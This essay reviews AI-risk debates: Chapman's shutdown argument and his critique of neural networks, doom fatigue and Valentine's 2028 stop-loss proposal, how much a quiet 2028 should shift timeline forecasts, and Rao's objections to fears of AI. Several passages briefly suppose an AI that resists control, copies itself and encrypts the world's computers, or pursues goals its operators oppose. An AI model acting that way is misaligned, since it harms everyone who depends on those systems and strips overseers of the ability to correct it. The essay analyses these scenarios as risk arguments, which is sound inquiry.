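One of the MetaFilter commenters warns of "criti-hype", criticism that makes AI sound so powerful that people want to invest in it. Chapman risks this when he writes about apocalypse, but much less when he writes that AI is shoddy and unreliable. A warning that software could take over the world would probably deter an executive from buying it less than a warning that it will get a tenth of the invoices wrong.

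One rationalist reviewer particularly liked that Chapman treats AI as a consumer hazard, comparable to a carcinogen in food, that deserves both legal and social penalties. Consumer protection has a record of success, and people can work on it without being good at the mathematics of alignment. The reviewer also thought that Chapman was too quick to dismiss alignment theory as abstract. This is a fair complaint, because people could have safer recommenders and better passwords and still not know how to control a system smarter than its makers if someone built one.

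### A few dozen bad stories and no good ones

Chapman writes in the introduction that people have come up with a few dozen reasonably detailed and plausible scenarios in which AI goes badly, and "zero that lead to good outcomes". He concludes that "we should shut AI down" unless we can find "some specific beneficial path" and "gain some confidence in taking it".

We can learn almost nothing about probabilities by counting scenarios. Thirty mutually exclusive bad scenarios with a 0.2% chance each have only a 6% chance in total. A future in which AI is fairly useful and often annoying could have a 60% chance, even though nobody has written it up because it would make a dull story. Disasters are also easier to describe in detail, because a war can start with one mistake, while a good outcome usually comes from thousands of separate improvements, too many for one story.

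Chapman makes a version of this objection himself. In a later chapter, he criticizes superintelligence scenarios for treating the future as either infinitely good or infinitely bad, and he thinks messy futures with both good and bad are probably more likely. If so, counting bad stories against good ones leaves out most of what could happen.

Chapman could make a better argument, which is that the people who build AI bear the burden of proof. A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that the drug is safe and works, and the regulator doesn't have to predict which organ it will damage. On this view, AI's builders should have to explain where their work is leading, even though nobody knows the odds of a disaster, because they are the ones putting everyone at risk.

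This seems right for systems that could do enormous, irreversible harm. But regulators let companies test a drug on a few people and then on more, because that is how they find out whether it works. A rule that nobody may proceed without a specific and trustworthy path to a good future would have stopped the printing press and the early internet. It would also require Chapman to support the shutdown with a reasonably detailed story in which the major governments all switch off profitable AI, nobody cheats, and people are better off afterward. He admits that no realistic approach can avoid questions of power and politics.

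Suppose AI would save 10 million lives over the next 20 years, mostly through better medicine, and a shutdown would lose all of them. The middle column below shows how much the shutdown would have to lower the chance of a disaster during those 20 years to save as many lives as it loses. The right-hand column shows the reduction needed if scientists could save 8 million of the 10 million without the AI.

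| Deaths in the disaster | Reduction needed if shutdown costs 10 million lives | Reduction needed if it costs 2 million lives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | Impossible | 40 percentage points |
| 80 million (about as many as in World War II) | 12.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 8 billion (nearly everyone) | 0.125 points | 0.025 points |

These numbers are invented and count only deaths, so they leave out poverty, oppression and the loss of future generations. But they show why a focus on moderate apocalypses makes a shutdown harder to justify. Even a very small probability of extinction can justify a shutdown, but the probability of another world war would have to be much larger. Chapman refuses to estimate any of these probabilities. The numbers also show why he spends several chapters on science. The less we need AI for medical progress, the less we would lose from a shutdown and the smaller the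 risk that would justify one.

Rationalist readers raised other objections. One flatly rejected the claim that there are no good scenarios and mentioned the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds tend to arrive at the same basic concepts because those concepts reflect the world's structure. If it is true, researchers might find something close to our idea of human welfare inside an AI and direct the AI toward it. This would be real progress on alignment, but the hypothesis is unproven, and an AI that can represent human welfare won't necessarily pursue it.

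Some predicted catastrophes have come true, though the same reader argued that such predictions have a poor record and would be surprised if any had. Many people had warned that a hurricane could flood New Orleans before Katrina did so in 2005, and epidemiologists had warned for decades about a pandemic like the one that began in 2019. Far more predicted catastrophes never happen, so it makes sense to start with a low probability for any one scenario, but not to put it near zero when the mechanism is well understood.

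Readers also disagreed about whether a shutdown is possible. One thought that each company and country has good reason to race, whatever would be best for everyone. Another asked how it could be rational to race toward something that is very likely to kill you. Whether racing is rational depends on how likely the racers think disaster is. If a company's leaders think the danger is 5% and expect a rival to build the AI anyway, racing might add little to their own risk and a lot to their profits. If they think it is 90%, winning is nearly worthless. Chapman's moderate apocalypses make the race harder to stop, because the winner can hope to survive one.

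A third reader thought the world would ban powerful AI only after it caused a huge disaster short of extinction. If this is right, governments might not do what Chapman recommends to prevent moderate apocalypses until one has happened.

### Could science speed up without it?

The best moral reason to build more powerful AI is that it might cure diseases and make people richer. Chapman takes this seriously, but he suspects that powerful general AI is unnecessary for these goals, or even irrelevant to them. His call to shut AI down has a fairly large exception for "narrow" systems that specialize in a technical task, such as predicting the shape of a protein. He thinks these are probably feasible, useful and safe, and he wants people to build them instead.

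His main reason for doubt is that nobody knows what role intelligence plays in science. He suggests looking at what the most successful scientists do differently from mediocre ones before assuming that a more intelligent machine would make discoveries faster. Progress also requires experiments, and he thinks the proposals he has seen for speeding it up by automating experiments with AI are mistaken.

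Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, with three years of thinking, designing and writing and seven years of lab work and trials. If AI does the first part ten times as fast, the project still takes 7.3 years, which is about 1.4 times as fast. Even if the first part took no time, the project would take seven years. AI could help more than this by choosing better experiments, predicting which drugs will fail or running many tests at once. But it can't make a side effect that takes two years to develop appear any sooner.

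Chapman thinks we already know how to speed up science dramatically, by no longer obstructing it. He also recommends training ordinary scientists to work more like exceptional ones and encouraging what he calls "scenius", the communal genius that comes from an unusually good group of people working near one another. The longer chapter notes on Play Podcasts' *Fluidity* cite Matt Clancy's review of the evidence that scientific progress has slowed and an essay in which Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen call for a new science of progress.

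These proposals are worth trying whatever happens with AI. But they don't show that AI adds little, since both could help. Readers could also fairly ask Chapman for a specific path to these reforms. Governments and universities have known about wasteful grant applications and risk-averse funding for decades, and they may not be easier to reform than AI companies are to regulate.

### Does Amodei meet the demand?

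In October 2024 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay about how AI could make the world better. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *life liberty and superintelligence*, Amodei imagines that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific progress into a decade or so, and perhaps secure the long-term dominance of Western democracies. The foundation considers the essay one of the most sophisticated and concrete descriptions so far of what it would mean for AI to go well.

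This should count as a good scenario by the standard Chapman applies to bad ones, because it is reasonably detailed and at least as plausible as a world war that starts with a recommender system. Anyone who repeats his argument today should therefore no longer say "zero".

But Chapman asks for a specific path and some confidence in taking it. Amodei's essay mostly describes the benefits that would follow if companies built very capable AI and kept it under control. Those benefits are a reason to pursue AI, but a reader who fears that the AI will resist control, or that people will use it to seize power, learns little about how to prevent this.

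They also disagree about the science. Making a century of progress in a decade means going ten times as fast, so the drug that used to take ten years would have to take one. The seven years of lab work and trials in the example above would have to shrink drastically, and Chapman doubts that intelligence can do that. The political benefit would worry him too, because an AI that could secure the dominance of one group of countries for generations would be an enormous pool of power that people outside those countries could do little to check.

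A better answer to Chapman would start with one benefit and work through it. For instance, a company might propose an AI that designs antibiotics, say which labs would test them, limit what else the system could do, and name the results that would make the company stop. People could gain confidence in such a specific plan step by step. The system would also look a lot like the narrow AI that Chapman already supports. So his demand is fairly easy to meet for particular uses of AI, but very hard for the project of building machines that can do everything.

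The strongest new evidence against Chapman's doubts about AI-led research is a set of 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, written by one of its models. If even a modest fraction are both correct and interesting, it will be hard to argue that this kind of AI can't contribute to research.

Some of the manuscripts lack a computer-checked proof, and OpenAI has acknowledged that those could contain errors, so for now their results are closer to promising claims than to discoveries. If a specialist needed two weeks to check each manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person about 28 years. A computer can check the steps of a proof very quickly if the proof is written in a formal language, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what it is supposed to mean.

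Mathematics is also the field where Chapman's point about experiments matters least, because mathematicians don't have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Progress could be fast there and still slow in medicine. A fairer test of his view would be whether labs that use general-purpose AI bring working treatments to patients years sooner than similar labs that use only narrow tools. Even if they did, he could still be right that the risks are too high.

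### What is wrong with neural networks?

*Gradient Dissent* is Chapman's technical case against the methods behind nearly all current AI. Its title is a pun on gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. A network is a formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers run an example through it, measure how wrong the answer is, and use a method called backpropagation, or "backprop", to work out which way to nudge each number to make the error slightly smaller. After many repetitions the network gives good answers, but nobody chose the individual numbers or knows what most of them do.

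Chapman calls neural networks extremely expensive, poorly understood, "unfixably unreliable", deceptive, data hungry and inherently limited in what they can do. He also objects to their name and to other comparisons with the brain, which he calls "backpropaganda". He thinks they make the technology sound better understood than it is and help justify its continued use.

Chapman's best example is image recognition. He suspected as early as 2016 that networks that label photographs relied on color and texture, even when they seemed to recognize a leopard by its overall shape, as a person does. Studies cited in the notes on Play Podcasts support him. The notes also list a blog post titled "Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears"; a classifier that relies on spots can mistake the sofa for the animal. He concludes that these networks are powerful because they check for a vast number of simple,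 shallow patterns at once.

This example also counts against the word "unfixably". The title of another paper in the same list, by Geirhos and colleagues, says that standard image networks are biased toward texture and that "Increasing Shape Bias Improves Accuracy and Robustness". The researchers found a defect, changed the training and got a better network. That doesn't prove that every defect can be fixed the same way, and a network could always have others that nobody has found. But unreliability comes in degrees, and a system that is wrong once in 10,000 cases is suitable for many jobs where using one that is wrong once in ten would be reckless.

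Chapman thinks AI researchers have neglected the kind of understanding that would matter most for safety, which he describes as run-time, task-relevant and algorithmic. Much research on networks studies how they change during training, but Chapman wants to know what a finished network does, step by step, when someone uses it for a particular job. A hospital that uses a network to detect tumors, for example, needs to know whether the network looks at the tumor or at the label that the cancer clinic's scanner prints in the corner of the image. Some researchers do study this, and Chapman cites several, including Chris Olah, who has traced how groups of artificial neurons detect curves and other features.

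He also argues that current AI isn't really engineering, because engineers work from a scientific understanding of their materials. But engineers built useful steam engines before anyone understood thermodynamics, and doctors gave patients aspirin for decades before they knew how it worked. They relied on testing and wide safety margins. Boilers still exploded and killed people, and governments eventually required inspections, so the comparison supports Chapman's demand for stricter rules better than it supports a ban.

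One MetaFilter commenter suspects that Chapman is angry because neural networks became popular instead of the technology he worked on in the 1980s. He may be, but that doesn't affect whether a network confuses sofas with leopards. More importantly, his criticisms of text generators date from just after ChatGPT appeared. He wrote that they were highly unreliable and unable to do many things people might want. The OpenAI manuscripts suggest that their abilities, at least, were much less limited than he thought, although a model can write an excellent proof and still make things up in its next answer.

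Chapman considers AI both shoddy and capable of wrecking civilization. These claims are compatible because an unreliable system does more damage when more people depend on it.

Chapman thinks that very different methods could plausibly fix all the defects of text generators. The research he cites includes systems that look up passages in a large collection of documents instead of relying only on what the network learned in training. He then asks whether fixing the defects would be good. It would probably be good for the health ministry, since officials could check where an answer came from. But Mooglebook's owners could also use a cheaper and more reliable text generator, and if the company still earned its money from outrage, they would get better at producing it.

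## What is doom fatigue, and is it a reason to worry less?

While Chapman wants much of today's AI shut down, some people who have lived with the subject for years would mostly like a rest from it. Doom fatigue is weariness with dread of an AI catastrophe, or with talk about it, and people use the word for at least three conditions:

- Someone is exhausted but believes in the danger as firmly as before, much as a nurse can be sick of night shifts without doubting medicine.
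- Someone has lost interest. They haven't reconsidered the argument, but work, family and other news have crowded it out.
- Someone thinks the danger is smaller or further off, because dates on which they expected a disaster have passed.

Only the person in the last case has changed their mind about AI. Other people can't easily tell the difference, because all three post less about doom than they used to.

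### Worn out and still convinced

Tyler Alterman, once director of growth at the Centre for Effective Altruism, had assumed that he had to give up much of ordinary life to think clearly and save lives. Then he fell into a crushing depression, which a severe stress-related gut illness made worse, and he couldn't work for a few years. He told Burton, for her article in The New Atlantis, that he came to realize the kinds of creativity he had dismissed as useless were essential to his functioning. He had also been screening people for whether they would make good allies in work on existential risk, and now he longed for friends he simply had an affinity with.

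This story is not about probability. The man Burton describes still wants to save the world, but now thinks intuition would help. In the comments under his own 2022 essay, *Effective altruism in the garden of ends*, he stressed that he very much agreed with the broad philosophy of effective altruism. It is also unclear how much of the damage came from AI in particular. His employer promoted many causes, so someone could burn out there without ever thinking about superintelligence.

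A commenter on the essay worried that when brilliant young people burn themselves out in despair, altruism looks like a life of suffering and fewer people want to take it up. The commenter added that this gradual harm might not matter to someone who expects AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) within a few years, but didn't expect it that soon.

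The reception of a famous post by Yudkowsky shows how differently people can feel about the same bleak forecast. In April 2022 he announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy, "Death with Dignity". A reply post, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, summarizes his claims:

1. Humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work.
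2. The right thing to do is to maximize the log odds of humanity's survival.
3. The way to do that is to adopt the mindset of "dying with dignity".

The odds of survival are the chance of survival divided by the chance of doom. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling of the odds counts the same, so raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. This way of scoring gives people something to achieve even if they will probably fail.

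Many readers couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky meant his post because he published it on April Fools' Day. He and Nate Soares both endorsed a later comment explaining that the title was a joke, and so was an answer that half pretended the whole post was a joke. Yudkowsky had said much the same thing, in the same terms, the previous November.

One reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears, and asked how to live with the idea that humanity is doomed. Another was dismayed by how many people had upvoted it, and didn't expect it to make anyone happier or more productive. A third concluded that the experts weren't going to save the world and decided to try to solve alignment.

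*Play to your outs* accepts Yudkowsky's first two claims for the sake of argument and rejects only the mindset, which it says sounds "demotivating and depressing". (In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win you the hand.) *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* is more sympathetic to the mindset. It argues that people who think nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing, and either lie in bed depressed or spend a big tech salary on short-term pleasures. It interprets Yudkowsky as offering them a way to keep working.

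MIRI kept working but changed its focus. Soares wrote at the end of 2020 that a research push begun in 2017 had largely failed. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) reported that broad public communication and policy change had become the institute's top priority. MIRI's staff had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, though an outsider who noticed only that the institute was doing less research might have guessed that they were less worried.

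### When the audience moves on

A loss of interest is easier to see in the public than in any one person. In March 2026, Taylor Owen's technology podcast *Machines Like Us* released an interview with Soares titled "Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?" The introduction describes a time when more than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause and famous AI researchers traveled the world warning of extinction. Then, according to the show, "we moved on", and people began to use AI at work, at school and to plan their children's birthday parties.

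People in this account became less afraid because they got used to a product, not because anyone refuted the argument for extinction. It is hard to stay frightened of something that helps with everyday tasks like choosing a cake. Their experience is good evidence that today's chatbots are useful and mostly harmless for such tasks. But Yudkowsky and Soares fear systems far more capable than people, and years of pleasant experience with weaker systems are little evidence of whether anyone could control those.

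The claim that everyone stopped talking is also exaggerated. Machines Like Us had run an episode called "Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World" the previous October. Yudkowsky and Soares's book reached the New York Times bestseller list, according to Persuasion's interview with Soares, and public radio covered Soares in Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025). Attention probably did dip over the following winter, but public alarm was back by September 2026. Anyone who had lowered their estimate in March because the topic felt stale would have had to raise it again six months later, only because other people were talking about it.

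Soares hadn't lost interest. The introduction to his interview with the Carnegie Endowment describes him as mourning "humanity's possible lost future" while campaigning for a halt.

### Valentine's appointment for 2028

A writer who goes by Valentine makes the fullest case for treating weariness as a warning sign. According to his LessWrong profile, he had spent about a decade trying to save the world when he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught rationalist techniques, in 2012. He left in 2018. Two years later he realized that he had been using fear of the world's end "like an addictive drug", and he tried to quit cold turkey. He now describes his work as something like a fusion of game theory and Buddhist Tantra, which puts him close to post-rationalism, though he still writes for rationalists.

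Valentine's *Consider chilling out in 2028* (2025) asks the AI risk community around LessWrong to pause and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if January 2028 arrives and the situation "feels basically like it does today". Valentine doesn't ask anyone to stop before then. He had preordered Yudkowsky and Soares's book and hoped their campaign would work. He compares the proposal to a collective stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell if a price falls to a set level. Investors make this decision while calm so they don't have to make it in a panic.

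He relies mostly on what he has seen since he joined the community in 2011. Talk about AI reminds him of a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to rise in pitch forever but is actually a loop. The danger seems closer and more dire each year, yet people are still here to discuss it. When his parents were young, people warned them that the air would become unbreathable by the 1970s, and they later lived through alarms over the Y2K computer bug and the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012. The Mayan calendar was never a threat, but programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, so the uneventful New Year's Day in 2000 doesn't show that they were wrong to worry.

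He is more persuasive about strategy. For about two decades, he writes, the community has tried to frighten people into donating money, frightening others or doing alignment research. Fear makes sense in a burning house, where everyone has to move at once, but it works badly in a house that is sinking into quicksand over decades. Nobody can stay alarmed for that long, and the occupants end up exhausted and just as trapped. Valentine thinks fear has also made people treat each other worse, through deceit about what projects were for and a habit of dismissing outsiders as "NPCs", the background characters in a video game. He suspects that some efforts backfired, and says CFAR's main contribution was arguably to help inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI.

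He also misses the hope he found in 2011, when people wanted to make the whole species saner and send it into space. He thinks only the wish not to die has replaced that vision. When adults take a toxic marker from a toddler, they offer a colorful whisk in its place, because it is easier for the child to look at something else than to stop looking. So he would like people to use 2028 to discuss what future they want, including one in which AI stalls for a long time.

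Valentine's most personal suggestion is that many very smart people carry pain from before they could speak, and that talk of doom is how they cry out to be held. This may be true of some of them, but people can be right about a danger even if childhood pain drives their fear of it. Valentine himself says there is "a real concern" underneath the desperate tone.

### Most forecasts don't come due in 2028

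Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that the date made little sense. Most people he knows with reasonably short timelines think AGI is most likely to arrive around 2032 to 2037. He roughly estimated that the proposal would be the wrong strategy under about 80% of the predictions on record, because those forecasters don't expect anything terrible to have happened by 2028. Another commenter, whose median was 2030 to 2032, said that in 2028 it would still feel like only a few years were left.

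Valentine thanked Habryka and said he hadn't known this, because nearly everyone he heard from was worried about the next few years. His impression is understandable, since surprising predictions get more attention, as a commenter pointed out, and the best-known forecast of 2025 was *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario with its own animated website. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, joined the discussion to say that he had sincerely believed the timeline was that short. He had since moved his estimate to 50% by the end of 2028, about a year later than before, and found it pleasant that his timelines were getting longer again.

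If 2028 is quiet, people who learned about AI risk from viral forecasts should therefore change their minds more than people who followed duller ones. The first group would also have learned that popularity is a bad way to choose a forecast.

Valentine accepted that he had made some wrong assumptions and that a date everyone would respect is hard to find. But he was more interested in whether distress was inflating the talk of doom, and asked what people could observe by 2028 that would show whether it was. A year without catastrophe wouldn't settle this by itself, because a calm forecaster who expects doom in 2034 and a frightened one who keeps postponing the date would both still be worried in January 2028.

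### How far should a quiet 2028 move anyone?

A predicted date that passes without the event is a legitimate reason to believe less in short timelines, and we can estimate roughly how much less. Suppose someone thinks two views are equally likely to be right. The short-timeline view gives a 40% chance of a decisive event, such as the arrival of superintelligence, by the end of 2028, and the rival view gives 5%.

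If 2028 ends and nothing has happened, the short-timeline view had given that outcome a 60% chance and the rival had given it 95%. The new probability of the short-timeline view is

(0.5 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.3 ÷ 0.775 ≈ 39%.

The person's confidence in the short-timeline view falls from 50% to about 39%. That is a real change, but it would be strange to call it a refutation, since even on the short-timeline view, probably nothing would happen. The size of the change depends on how confident the forecast was. In this table, the probability of the event under the rival view is always 5%, and the person always starts at 50%.

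| Chance the short-timeline view gave to an event by the end of 2028 | Probability of that view after a quiet 2028 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 49% |
| 40% | 39% |
| 50% | 34% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 5% |

Kokotajlo's 2025 estimate belongs in the third row. Forecasters who expect AGI in the mid-2030s belong near the top, where an uneventful 2028 changes their view very little. Only someone who was nearly certain of an event by 2028 would have to abandon their view.

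The same calculation partly answers the Shepard tone problem. If the forecasts for each new period of the same length stayed at 40% on the short-timeline view and 5% on the rival view, a second quiet period would lower the probability of the short-timeline view to 29%, and a third to 20%. People who keep moving the date shouldn't reset that probability to 50% each time. But this only works if they say in advance how likely the event is and what would count as one. "Basically like it does today" is too vague, as Valentine more or less admits. One commenter did better, saying that if no AI had produced a groundbreaking scientific paper by 2027, they would lower their probability that current methods scale to superintelligence from about 80% to about 70%.

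As another commenter put it, if 2028 looks much like 2025, that is evidence for longer timelines but not much evidence about how dangerous superintelligence will be when it arrives. Suppose both views agree that superintelligence would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Under the short-timeline view, it is certain to arrive this century, while under the rival view the chance is 50%. The person's overall p(doom) for the century is then 15% at the start and about 13.5% after a quiet 2028. Their belief in short timelines has dropped by 11 percentage points, but the danger they should plan for has hardly changed, although they have more time to prepare for it.

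Evidence about the danger itself would be a better reason to lower one's p(doom). One example from the discussion is a slowdown in the invention of better algorithms, even though programmers everywhere had capable AI coding tools. That would suggest that AI systems can't improve themselves very fast, which would give people longer to notice and correct mistakes.

### What tiredness is a good reason for

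Several people agreed with Valentine's advice but not with its timing. One commenter, who had decided to take things easier because of burnout, proposed that most people should relax more now and sprint when the end gets near, unless they believe it is less than two years away. Sprinting now and relaxing in 2028 seemed to this commenter "exactly the wrong policy". Valentine agreed, but said he hadn't thought relaxing now was a real option for his readers.

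The commenters disagreed about how much rest people need. One works 50 to 70 hours a week, takes two to four weeks of vacation a year, and says he would work about as hard if his timelines became five years shorter or 15 years longer. Another replied that he used to say the same before he burned out, and that people become less productive after about 40 hours. A third doubted this because he had worked long hours for much longer than the 12 weeks or so that people can supposedly manage. People's experiences seem to vary too much for anyone to adopt another person's schedule on principle.

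A fourth commenter thought that people burn out when their effort stops producing results they can feel, not because they work long hours. Valentine says something similar about people who see their work have no effect on a problem they think is desperately urgent. If this is right, a vacation won't help for long, because the person will return to the same work. They might do better to switch to something with visible results, or to leave AI safety altogether. They can do this without feeling guilty or lowering their p(doom), since nobody is obliged to spend their life on the largest danger they believe in.

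Fatigue can be a reason to campaign differently, since a movement that expects to last until 2035 needs a message that doesn't reliably exhaust the people who spread it. Tired campaigners also have a good reason to hand the work to someone else. But their tiredness comes from the work, the fear and the company they keep, and none of these affects whether a superintelligence would have harmful goals.

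Exhaustion shouldn't raise someone's estimate of the risk either. Someone as depressed as Alterman was might find every bad outcome more believable, then find most of them less believable after a few months of sleep and better company, without having learned anything about AI. Such a person would be sensible to leave their estimate alone until they feel better, then look at the evidence again.

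## Why does Venkatesh Rao call fears of AI nonsensical?

Venkatesh Rao, the writer behind Ribbonfarm, thinks there was never a coherent argument for AI doom. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* (2022), he compares fear of AI to fear of ghosts or hell.

Rao shares what he calls normal fears about technology, for example that drones will kill more efficiently than guns, or that a bad software update will disable a whole fleet of Teslas and cause pile-ups. He rejects the "special" fear that AI threatens us in a way no other technology could. He traces that fear to hyperanthropomorphism, or crediting AI with "super" versions of human traits that people have never properly defined, such as consciousness, intentionality and general intelligence.

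### The argument, step by step

Rao doesn't number his premises, but the essay and his comments under it add up to roughly this:

1. In popular debate about AI, words like "intelligence" and "intention" have no clear meaning of their own. They gesture at what it is like to be a creature such as a human.
2. These words, and inflated versions such as "superintelligence", therefore make sense only if there is something it is like to be the thing they describe.
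3. There is something it is like to be a thing only if it has a coherent experience of a world.
4. An AI that has learned from text and pictures on the internet has no such experience, however large it gets.
5. An AI that did have such experience would pose only ordinary engineering risks.
6. Special fears of AI depend on the idea of a superintelligence with intentions of its own.

So special fears are meaningless when they are about systems like GPT-3, and misplaced when they are about an AI that experiences a world.

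The phrase "something it is like to be" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who asked what it is like to be a bat. A person could wear a helmet that turns sonar into pressure on the scalp and get a faint idea of a bat's life, but Nagel wanted to know what it is like for the bat. Most people would say this question has an answer for a bat but not for a rock. Rao arbitrarily draws the line between the two at about the salamander.

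Rao is open to the idea that a computer, unlike a rock, could have experience. He imagines someone replacing a salamander's brain cells bit by bit with circuits that do the same job. He can't see why the salamander's experience would have to disappear along the way, though he can't rule out that it would. He chose a salamander because it isn't clever. He thinks a machine's intelligence has little or nothing to do with whether there is something it is like to be that machine.

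Rao thinks people who fear AI pick something they can count, such as how many moves ahead a Go program looks, and treat an increase in that number as an increase in intelligence. They then assume that sentience is increasing too, and call the imagined result "AGI". Rao replies that a printed bus schedule arguably thinks 1,000 moves ahead.

This is a fair warning against careless extrapolation, since a program that beats everyone at Go could be useless at running a hospital. But one of Rao's readers pointed out that a bus schedule can't correct itself when roadworks close a street. A program that rerouted every bus in the city within a minute would have an ability that the schedule lacks. We could measure that ability without deciding whether it is like anything to be the program.

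### Why experience of a world matters to him

The psychologist William James described a baby's experience as a "blooming, buzzing confusion". Rao thinks a child develops a self out of this confusion because the real world has a structure to discover. Things near the child's hands and mouth feel solid, things farther away change in predictable ways as the child moves, and the moon looks flat. The child learns to sort all this into "me" and "not me", and eventually recognizes other minds.

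He argues that the internet offers an AI nothing comparable. He calls it a "random junk-heap" of recorded sensations and text, which isn't about the world the way a baby's view of a room is. At best, an AI trained on it could have something like a dream. He thinks a robot is a better candidate, because it has a location and a body to protect. He also allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, the program that learned Go by playing against itself, because it had a tiny world to act in.

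That concession makes it hard to apply the argument to current AI. GPT-3, one of the models Rao had in mind, learned to continue text. Companies now also train agents by trial and reward. An agent runs a program, gets a result and tries again, which is much closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned.

Text can also be about things in the world. A railway timetable is about trains, and someone who has never left home can use one to plan a journey that works. An AI can do the same, though whether it experiences anything is an open question.

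### Sharks, viruses and reactor meltdowns

One reader asked Rao in the comments what would happen if researchers did train a capable AI in a robot body. The reader wanted to know whether Rao thought that nobody would ever build it, that it wouldn't want to crush humanity, or that it wouldn't be able to. The reader rejected all three, partly because engineers might eventually run something like the mathematician John von Neumann's brain 100 times faster and make billions of copies.

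Rao replied that any AI with full experience of a world would automatically have properties that made alignment a normal engineering problem. At most, he wrote, it would be like aligning with sharks or the Covid virus. He thinks extra computing power makes little difference because the hard part is coping with reality. An agent with 100 times a human's computing power wouldn't be 100 times as effective. He suspects that humans are already close to the point where more brainpower stops helping, and suggests this is partly why evolution hasn't produced anything smarter.

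He could easily be right about diminishing returns, but they would have to be extreme to make such an AI harmless. Suppose effectiveness grows only with the tenth root of computing power. An AI with 100 times as much computing power as a person would then be 100^0.1, or about 1.6, times as effective. Even that modest advantage would matter if a company ran 10,000 copies of the AI day and night. The point about evolution is weaker still, because large brains use a lot of energy and make childbirth dangerous, and neither limit applies to a data center.

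Another commenter described a deliberately modest disaster, in which an AI using no new technology copies itself and encrypts the hard disks of most of the world's computers. Rao thought even this was well within the scope of normal engineering, and compared it to reactor meltdowns and chemical leaks. The commenter answered that people survive a meltdown, write a report and do something differently next time, but might not get that chance with AI. Rao said he thought debate across this divide was largely futile and that he was content to let history judge. The commenter replied that if Rao's side was wrong, everyone would be dead and nobody could say "I told you so".

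"Ordinary" describes the kind of risk, not its size. Rao's list of normal fears includes nuclear weapons that could end the world, and SARS-CoV-2 killed millions of people. Someone could therefore agree that AI poses only ordinary engineering risks and still think it might kill everyone. The real disagreement is over whether the usual engineering methods are good enough. Engineers make bridges safer by studying the ones that fall down, but this doesn't work if the first serious AI failure kills everyone.

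### AI as borrowed experience

In his May 2021 essay "Superhistory, Not Superintelligence", Rao calls AI "Artificial Time", meaning recorded experience that people can attach to their own minds. A company uses enormous computers to condense a vast amount of data into a model, which can often run on a cheap device. Someone with a phone can therefore draw on far more experience than anyone could acquire in a lifetime. Ordinary teaching passes on much less. A reader of Rao's essay, for example, gets his conclusions but not the decades of experience behind them.

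Rao's main example is the chess player Magnus Carlsen, who won the world title in 2013 against an opponent 21 years older. Carlsen grew up playing against chess programs, so Rao suggests that he might be about 200 years old in chess experience. Rao, who was 46, also thought a good writing assistant could let him write like a 1,046-year-old. He admits he made these numbers up.

He also thinks most human experience is repetitive. A stable town of 10,000 people accumulates a million years of life in a century, but Rao guesses that only about 230 of those years would remain without the repetition. AI systems can get past this limit by generating new experience, as AlphaGo Zero did when it played itself.

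This is a good description of how many people use AI. A young doctor who asks a model about a rare disease benefits from thousands of cases that she will never see, and she still decides what to do. But the description is reassuring mainly because a sensible person supplies the aims. A thief could use 1,000 years of burglary experience. A company could also let the system act by itself, and the system would then use its experience to pursue whatever aims its training happened to produce.

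The idea that a language model can lend someone 1,000 years of useful experience is also hard to reconcile with Rao's later claim that internet data isn't about anything. For that experience to be useful, the text the model learned from must have been about the world in some sense. Rao concedes in the 2022 essay that his own model might also be philosophical nonsense, though of a different kind.

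### Winning without wanting

The main reply to Rao is that the usual case for AI risk doesn't depend on AI having experiences. It requires only that an AI competently pursue goals, some of which conflict with ours. *The case for AI catastrophe, in four steps* (Linch, 2026) begins with companies that are building systems to outperform humans at almost all economically and militarily relevant tasks. We can judge whether a system does a task better than a person by its results. David Chapman, who shares Rao's dislike of treating AI as a mind, also thinks it could be dangerous without being mind-like.

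"Goal" and "intelligence" can be defined fairly plainly. A system has a goal, in this sense, if it keeps steering toward some result when circumstances change, whether or not it has an inner life. It is more intelligent if it can do this in a wider range of situations and against harder obstacles. Rao accepts that a thermostat has a simple intention of this kind. He objects that people use the same word for a thermostat and an inscrutable god without showing that the two have anything in common. But many systems fall between them, such as a drone that flies around a storm to deliver a package, or an agent that tries different ways to repair a program until one works.

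Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Rao that people shouldn't project human traits onto machines. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the idea that AIs will turn on us because they resent working without pay. Nobody has given a reason to expect an AI to feel resentment.

Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against "mechanomorphism", the assumption that an AI must behave like a stereotypical machine. Someone who makes this mistake might expect an AI to destroy humanity the way a runaway lawn mower destroys a flower bed, without understanding that anyone objects. They think a sufficiently capable AI would know exactly what its operators wanted, but worry that it wouldn't care.

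Their best example is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. In 1989 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, said that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 he called one of Deep Blue's pawn sacrifices "a wonderful and extremely human move", and in 1997 he lost a match to it. Deep Blue found good moves by searching through an enormous number of possibilities, without any love of chess or desire to win. A person would have needed inspiration to find some of those moves.

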